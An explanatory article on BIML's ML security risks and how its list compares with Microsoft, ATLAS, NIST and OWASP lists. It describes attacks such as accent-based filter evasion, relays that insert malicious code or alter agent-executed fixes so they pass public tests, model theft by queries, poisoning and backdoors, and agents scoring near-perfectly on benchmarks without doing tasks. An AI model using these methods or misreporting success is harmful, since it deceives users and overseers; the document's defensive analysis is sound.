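Overfitting is clearly a security risk for a model trained on private records. For other models it is mainly a quality problem, unless someone shows that it makes adversarial examples substantially easier to find. The gap between training and test performance is a poor safety test for an LLM, so engineers worried about memorisation should try to extract specific passages from the model.

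### Encoding integrity

Engineers usually filter, simplify or convert data before a model learns from them. BIML warns that the processed data can misrepresent the problem. In one example, engineers give a cat-and-dog classifier the metadata that cameras attach to photographs, hoping to improve its accuracy. If the dogs are all high-resolution stock photos and the cats are mostly Facebook memes, the model will probably learn to recognise the type of photograph instead of the animal.

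A more famous example is a classifier that seemed to distinguish huskies from wolves but detected snow instead. Its makers chose training photographs with snow behind the wolves to test whether people would notice the flaw. Kapoor and Narayanan cite an unintentional case, in which models that learned to detect pneumonia in images from one hospital did not work well on images from another because the hospitals produced their images in slightly different ways.

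Neither the snow nor the hospital images involve encoding in the usual sense, which supports Shostack's complaint about the name. The snow was in the original pictures, and the fault was in choosing those pictures. BIML discusses the huskies under "data entanglement", outside the top ten.

These shortcuts matter for security because they give an attacker an easy way to control the model's answer. Anyone can edit a photograph's metadata with free software. Someone who knows that a model relies on metadata or snow can fool it without computing gradients.

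Text can lose information when it is converted between character encodings. Unicode covers most of the world's writing systems, while the older ASCII standard has only unaccented Latin letters, digits and basic punctuation. BIML warns that converting Spanish from Unicode to ASCII may remove the accents, which would turn *año* (year) into *ano* (anus). Such errors are usually just embarrassing, but they can let an attack through if a filter runs before the conversion. An attacker can add an accent to a forbidden word so that the filter doesn't recognise it, and the conversion then restores the word before it reaches the model.

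Rik Farrow told McGraw in their 2024 interview that he had trouble understanding this risk. McGraw related it to tokenisation, which cuts text into tokens, and embedding, which represents each token as a list of numbers that the model adjusts during training. He called LLMs "really slippery" because "they do the encoding themselves", and he expected the resulting representations to be "nonhuman in very interesting ways".

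This describes embeddings well but tokenisation less well, because engineers normally set up tokenisation before training begins, as in Google's translation system. The difference affects how well BIML's main control for representation problems, manual review, can work. An engineer can inspect a tokeniser's vocabulary and see how it splits a Spanish word, but nobody can find an error comparable to a lost accent by reading through an embedding's millions of learned numbers.

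Tokenisation also affects how much text a model can process, because developers set the limit in tokens. Evertz and colleagues found that about 49% of vulnerable functions in program code were longer than 512 tokens, a common limit, and 29% were longer than 1,024. If software cuts off the rest, the model may classify a function as safe without processing the dangerous line. An attacker who knew the limit could put malicious code just beyond it. Leading commercial models accept much longer texts, so this is mainly a weakness of small, specialised detectors.

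### Output integrity

In an output integrity attack, someone alters a model's result before it reaches the recipient. For example, a bank's model might reject a loan application, and an attacker on the network might change the rejection to an approval. Nothing is wrong with the model, its training data or its input.

Security engineers have long used encrypted connections and digital signatures against tampering, but BIML says this kind is harder to notice when the model is opaque. A customer can check a shop's bill by adding up the prices, but a bank clerk who does not know how a model assesses loans has little reason to question a forged approval.

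Recent evidence comes from relays (also called routers), services that pass customers' requests to LLM providers, often at a lower price. A relay decrypts each message to forward it, so encryption does not stop the relay from changing it. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that agents cannot tell from the outside whether a relay has returned the provider's exact response or a substitute.

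Some relays abuse this position. Liu, Shou and colleagues tested 28 paid and 400 free relays in *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026) and found that nine, including one paid service, inserted malicious code into responses. Seventeen used login credentials that the researchers planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a researcher's account.

A later study of more conventional services was more reassuring. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 relays and confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 responses. The team chose services with public prices and ordinary payment methods. It sent harmless, one-off requests, so it could have missed relays that attack only during longer tasks. Four relays returned tool calls (requests for the user's software to do something) although the user had disabled them. None did so when the team repeated the test, and the cause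 is unknown.

The team also compared the relays' answers to factual questions with those from the official services. Seven of the ten cheaper relays gave noticeably different answers for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten. When the team repeated the comparison 11 to 18 days later for 35 pairs of relay and model, seven changed from suspicious to normal or the reverse. Poor reproducibility makes altered output harder to detect, because even honest services do not always give identical answers and so a customer cannot rely on checking for an exact match.

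Tampered outputs are more dangerous when software agents act on them directly, because no person has to read a result before it takes effect. In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a relay that changes only the part of a response that an agent will execute, then has the same model rewrite the surrounding text so that the style doesn't reveal the change. They tested it on real bug fixes for Django, a widely used framework for building websites. In 69.0% of cases, the altered fix failed a hidden security test but passed all the public tests, so the agent reported success.

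BIML's explanation accounts for only part of this result. The developers would miss the change mainly because their tests check whether the code works, not whether it is safe, and they could miss a human programmer's sabotage for the same reason. Opacity matters more for outputs that nobody can test, such as credit decisions.

The best remedy is a traditional one, the digital signature. Luo and colleagues propose that the provider sign the executable part of each response and that software on the user's computer check the signature before the agent acts. In their tests this blocked every altered response and added only 0.0167% to the response time. But providers have to cooperate, and Liu and colleagues reported in April 2026 that none enforced this kind of protection. Meanwhile, users can have their own software check every tool call against a list of permitted actions, as Wu and colleagues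 recommend. That would have stopped the disabled calls, but it would not catch a relay that changes the contents of a permitted call.

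## How does the list compare with other lists of machine learning threats?

Several organisations have listed what can go wrong with ML, and most of their lists catalogue attacks. The lists often use different names for the same thing. The O'Reilly book chapter *Known Security Risks of ML Systems* notes that experts have not fully agreed on which risks exist or what to call them.

### BIML's own list of attacks

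BIML published a taxonomy of attacks in May 2019, eight months before the top ten, and included it in the 2020 report. It sorts attacks into six types, by whether the attacker manipulates the system's behaviour or extracts information from it, and by whether the target is the training data, the input or the model. Data manipulation is poisoning, input manipulation includes adversarial examples, and model manipulation means publishing a model with a backdoor. Data extraction recovers details of the training set. Input extraction works backwards from an output to a secret input, for example from a recommended drug dose to facts in a patient's medical record. Model extraction, or model theft, copies the model.

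Model theft can be surprisingly easy. Suppose a lender's model uses logistic regression with 20 inputs and returns the probability p that an applicant will repay. Then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

The attacker does not know the 20 weights or the constant b, but each query supplies one equation, so 21 well-chosen queries are enough to solve for all 21 values. More complicated models take more work. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O’Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites researchers who reproduced a credit-risk model on the commercial service BigML with 1,150 queries in ten minutes. The attacker avoids the cost of training and can also use the copy to develop adversarial examples against the original.

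This attack shows why BIML distinguishes attacks from risks. Model theft exploits the risk that McGraw and colleagues call "steal the box", and it is much easier if the system returns confidence scores, which they list as a separate risk. If the lender answered only "approve" or "reject", each query would reveal far less. However, BIML warns that people find a system without confidence scores harder to use correctly.

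Input extraction and model theft are both missing from the top ten. Some of the ten are also missing from the taxonomy. Reproducibility is not an attack, and output tampering has no category because the taxonomy covers only attacks on data, inputs and models.

BIML compared its taxonomy with a 2019 draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The draft sorted attacks by target, technique and the attacker's knowledge of the system, and it also classified defences and consequences. BIML called it a helpful guide to the research literature but thought its own scheme was simpler and more useful to people securing a real system. But BIML's six categories do not separate attackers who have a copy of the model from those who can only send it queries, which makes an attack much harder.

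### Four outside lists

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* is the list most like BIML's. Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center published it in November 2019, two months before BIML's report. It describes 11 failures caused by an attacker and six that happen without one. They wrote it for software developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers, and illustrated the entries with examples from research. They tried an early version on teams across Microsoft, 23 outside partners, standards bodies and governments, and revised it in response. The 2019 text is still on Microsoft's site.

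In the trials, developers and lawyers tended to equate ML failures with familiar attacks such as data theft. The list therefore notes whether each of its 11 attacks involves unauthorised access in the traditional sense, and seven do not. For instance, someone who copies a model by querying it may be using the service as a paying customer would. This matters to lawyers because laws against hacking often depend on unauthorised access. BIML's top ten does not make this distinction.

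MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, organises its list by the stages of an attack. It published a threat matrix for ML with Microsoft and other partners in October 2020 and relaunched it as ATLAS in 2021. ATLAS is meant for security analysts defending working systems, and MITRE updates it continually. Each column names an attacker's goal, such as reconnaissance or gaining access, and lists techniques for achieving it. Case studies describe real incidents and researchers' demonstrations. An attacker might read a company's papers about its model, download a similar public model, develop adversarial examples on it and send them to the company. BIML would put most of this under adversarial examples, whereas ATLAS lists the steps as separate techniques.

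NIST's taxonomy is mainly meant to give researchers and engineers a common language. Dark Reading's *Researchers Map AI Threat Landscape, Risks* (2024) describes the January 2024 edition, which separates models that make predictions from models that generate content. NIST revised the taxonomy in March 2025. The main attacks on predictive models are evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy, and generative models are also vulnerable to prompt injection. The entries come largely from published research. NIST counted more than 5,000 papers on the subject in about two years, compared with fewer than 3,500 from 2011 to 2020.

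OWASP (2023), a largely volunteer software security community, wrote its Machine Learning Security Top Ten for developers, ML engineers and security specialists. OWASP still labels the list a draft and describes the AI Exchange and the GenAI Security Project as its two flagship AI projects.

Version 0.3 does not explain how the ten risks were chosen or ordered. It scores a sample scenario for each entry, but the scores don't account for the ranking. Data poisoning ranks second even though its exploitability score, 3 out of 5, is the lowest of the ten. The draft also shows signs of haste. It defines membership inference as manipulating the training data, which is closer to poisoning, but then gives an example of the usual membership inference attack.

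The table gives the nearest equivalent of each BIML risk in three of these lists. ATLAS is organised too differently to compare line by line, though its techniques include evading a model, poisoning its training data, compromising its suppliers and extracting data through its interface.

| BIML risk (2020) | Microsoft | NIST | OWASP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Adversarial examples | Perturbation attack; physical adversarial example | Evasion | Input manipulation |
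| 2. Data poisoning | Poisoning attack | Poisoning | Data poisoning |
| 3. Online system manipulation | Poisoning attack | Poisoning, in part | Model skewing |
| 4. Transfer learning attack | Supply chain attack; backdoor | Supply chain attack; backdoor poisoning | Transfer learning attack; supply chain attack |
| 5. Data confidentiality | Model inversion; membership inference; malicious provider | Privacy attacks | Model inversion; membership inference |
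| 6. Data trustworthiness | Common corruption, in part | Poisoning, in part | Data poisoning, in part |
| 7. Reproducibility | None | None | None |
| 8. Overfitting | Incomplete testing, in part | None | None |
| 9. Encoding integrity | None | None | None |
| 10. Output integrity | None | None | Output integrity attack |

### Where the lists agree and differ

The lists agree most on BIML's first five risks. Of these, they agree least on online manipulation, because other lists tend to treat it as a form of poisoning. Siva Kumar and colleagues, for example, classify the Tay chatbot case as poisoning. OWASP gives online manipulation a separate entry, with the example of a loan applicant who feeds a bank false information about past loans so that the retrained model becomes more favourable.

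None of the three lists has an entry for reproducibility, encoding integrity or overfitting, although OWASP mentions overfitting in its advice on preventing membership inference and model poisoning. Microsoft's nearest equivalents to overfitting cover systems that engineers tested under unrealistic conditions or whose environment has changed. In one example, software agents learned to avoid lava in a simulation, then failed when researchers moved the lava slightly. Overfitting is different because an overfit model does badly even on new data from the same source as its training data.

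These gaps are weak evidence that the three risks are unimportant. NIST set out to list attacks, and irreproducibility is not an attack. OWASP said it would cover problems that do not involve an attacker, but all ten of its entries describe attacks. Microsoft's omissions are stronger evidence, because its researchers were also looking for accidental failures but left these three out.

BIML's most obvious omission is model theft, which appears in all three other lists. BIML also has no entry for ordinary flaws in the software around a model. Microsoft lists these as "software dependencies", and OWASP describes an attacker who slips malicious code into a popular ML library. BIML's transfer learning risk covers the model an engineer downloads but not the library that runs it. Engineers can partly check both by comparing a file's hash, a short code computed from its contents, with the publisher's.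 Siva Kumar and colleagues cite research on a public collection of image models in which one model's hash did not match and 22 had no hash.

Two of OWASP's names, "transfer learning attack" and "output integrity attack", also appear in BIML's report, which came out three years earlier. It is unclear whether OWASP took them from BIML. OWASP's draft does not credit BIML for either name, the reference sections under both entries are empty, and none of the report's four authors is among the listed contributors. However, OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security References* lists BIML's taxonomy and its later analysis of LLMs, so people in the wider organisation know the group's work.

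BIML and OWASP define output integrity in much the same way, but their definitions of transfer learning risk differ. BIML's concern is an engineer who builds on a bad base model, while in OWASP's definition the attacker does the fine-tuning. The shared names are plain descriptions that the two groups could have chosen independently.

### BIML's 2024 list for language models

In January 2024, McGraw, Figueroa, Bonett and Katie McMahon applied the same kind of analysis to LLMs. They identified 81 risks and again picked a top ten. Its items match those on the 2020 list only approximately, because several of them combine older risks.

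| Rank | LLM risk (2024) | Nearest risk in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recursive pollution | None in the ten; three "looping" risks in the 78 |
| 2 | Data debt | Data trustworthiness (6th) |
| 3 | Improper use | Transfer learning attack (4th), in part |
| 4 | Black box opacity | None in the ten; "inscrutability" in the 78 |
| 5 | Prompt manipulation | Adversarial examples (1st) |
| 6 | Poison in the data | Data poisoning (2nd) |
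| 7 | Reproducibility economics | Reproducibility (7th) |
| 8 | Data ownership | Data confidentiality (5th), in part |
| 9 | Model trustworthiness | None in the ten |
| 10 | Encoding integrity | Encoding integrity (9th) |

Online manipulation, overfitting and output integrity have no separate headings in the new list. Reproducibility has become a problem of cost. McGraw told Farrow that researchers cannot build two LLMs just to compare them when each costs over $100 million. Data debt is the accumulated error and poison in datasets too big for anyone to check. Improper use means applying an LLM to work that is not really word prediction, and the interview gives medicine as an example.

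The new list also places more responsibility on the companies that build the models. Dark Reading reports that BIML tied 23 of the 81 risks to the "black box", meaning decisions that developers such as OpenAI and Google make without telling their customers. BIML wants governments to regulate these developers, not just the people who use their models. In Duo's *For AI Risk, ‘The Real Answer Has to be Regulation’*, McGraw says vendors should have to disclose what they collected from the internet.

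Recursive pollution is BIML's name for model output that enters the training data of later models and carries its errors with it. In 2020 the group listed this kind of loop under raw data, inputs and outputs, but left it out of the top ten. Its example was a rumour that Google Translate had learned from web pages it had translated itself. LLMs made the problem general, because their developers train on text from the whole web and their users publish the output there. In its 2024 report, BIML warns that ML systems "should not eat their own output". Journal of Cyber Policy's *Machine Learning Think Tank Warns of Serious Risks With Large Language Models* quotes McGraw naming recursive pollution and data debt as the two biggest risks.

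The best-known evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers repeatedly trained a language model on its own output. Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* reports that by the ninth generation, a prompt about 14th-century architecture produced a list of jackrabbit types. When the researchers kept some of the original data in each round, the damage was minor.

A simple model suggests why. Suppose each round of training adds one unit of error, and the new model also inherits errors in proportion to s, the share of its data that an earlier model wrote. Then

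Eₙ₊₁ = 1 + s × Eₙ

If s is 1, the error grows by one unit every round without limit. If s is 0.5, it levels off at 1 / (1 − 0.5), or 2 units, and if s is 0.9, it levels off at 10. The real process is messier, but the danger depends on how much human writing stays in the training data. Developers can avoid a collapse into nonsense by keeping their older collections. McGraw's concern about new material is harder to dismiss. He told Farrow that any collection made after 2021 is "pretty suspect", but a model needs newer text to know about recent events. Still, the experiment's milder result weakens the case for putting this risk first.

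OWASP's separate top ten for LLM applications puts prompt injection first and disclosure of sensitive information second in its 2025 edition. Help Net Security's *LLMs are everywhere in your stack and every layer brings new risk*, which covers a security company's report based on that list, also finds that prompt injection dominates discussion. OWASP's ranking differs from BIML's largely because the two lists serve different readers. A developer who adds a chatbot to a shop's website can limit what an injected instruction can do, but can't clean the data the model was trained on years earlier. BIML was addressing people who might influence how companies build the models.

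### Can testing show that a system is secure?

McGraw also objects to how people use attack lists. He told Farrow, "You cannot pen test your way to security." In penetration testing, or pen testing, friendly experts try to break into a system. McGraw was annoyed that the White House had backed such an exercise for AI models at DEF CON, a hacker conference. He accused NIST of believing that testers can declare a new system secure if it withstands all the known attacks.

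The accusation seems unfair to NIST's taxonomy. Apostol Vassilev, one of its authors, told Dark Reading that practically all the available defences are limited and incomplete, and he expected a long cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders. McGraw's logical point is still sound. If testers make 300 independent attempts with a known type of attack and all of them fail, they can be about 95% confident that this type succeeds less than 1% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05, but they have learned nothing about attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

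In *No Security Meter for AI*, published in May 2026, BIML extended the argument to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The group says that publishing a benchmark often contaminates it, presumably because the questions and answers end up in training data. It also cites researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, who found ways to get near-perfect scores on eight prominent tests of AI agents without completing a single task. Those tests measure capability, so the finding does not directly discredit security tests. BIML also says that a model can be good at security tasks without being secure itself.

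As an alternative, the executive summary that Schneier reproduces recommends cleaning up training data and following good assurance processes. It points to the Building Security In Maturity Model, which records what companies do to make their software secure. Like testing, this approach is limited, because a company can follow every recommended practice and still release an insecure product. BIML acknowledges this limit, saying that no method will provide a meter.

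Catalogues of attacks still have more modest uses. A successful test attack proves that a weakness exists, and engineers can repeat it after a fix to see whether the fix worked. Microsoft used its list to write severity ratings that its incident responders apply to reported flaws. Records of real incidents also show what attackers choose to do. Daryan Dehghanpisheh, the head of the security company Protect AI, told Dark Reading that a thief would find it easier to look up a company's ML engineers on LinkedIn and trick them than to attack the model. A review that concentrates on a model and its data could easily miss this kind of attack.

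Design reviews are better than incident catalogues at finding problems that have not yet caused many incidents. BIML described feedback loops in 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT was released, when a catalogue would have had few incidents to record. But BIML left them out of that year's top ten and only later considered them more important.
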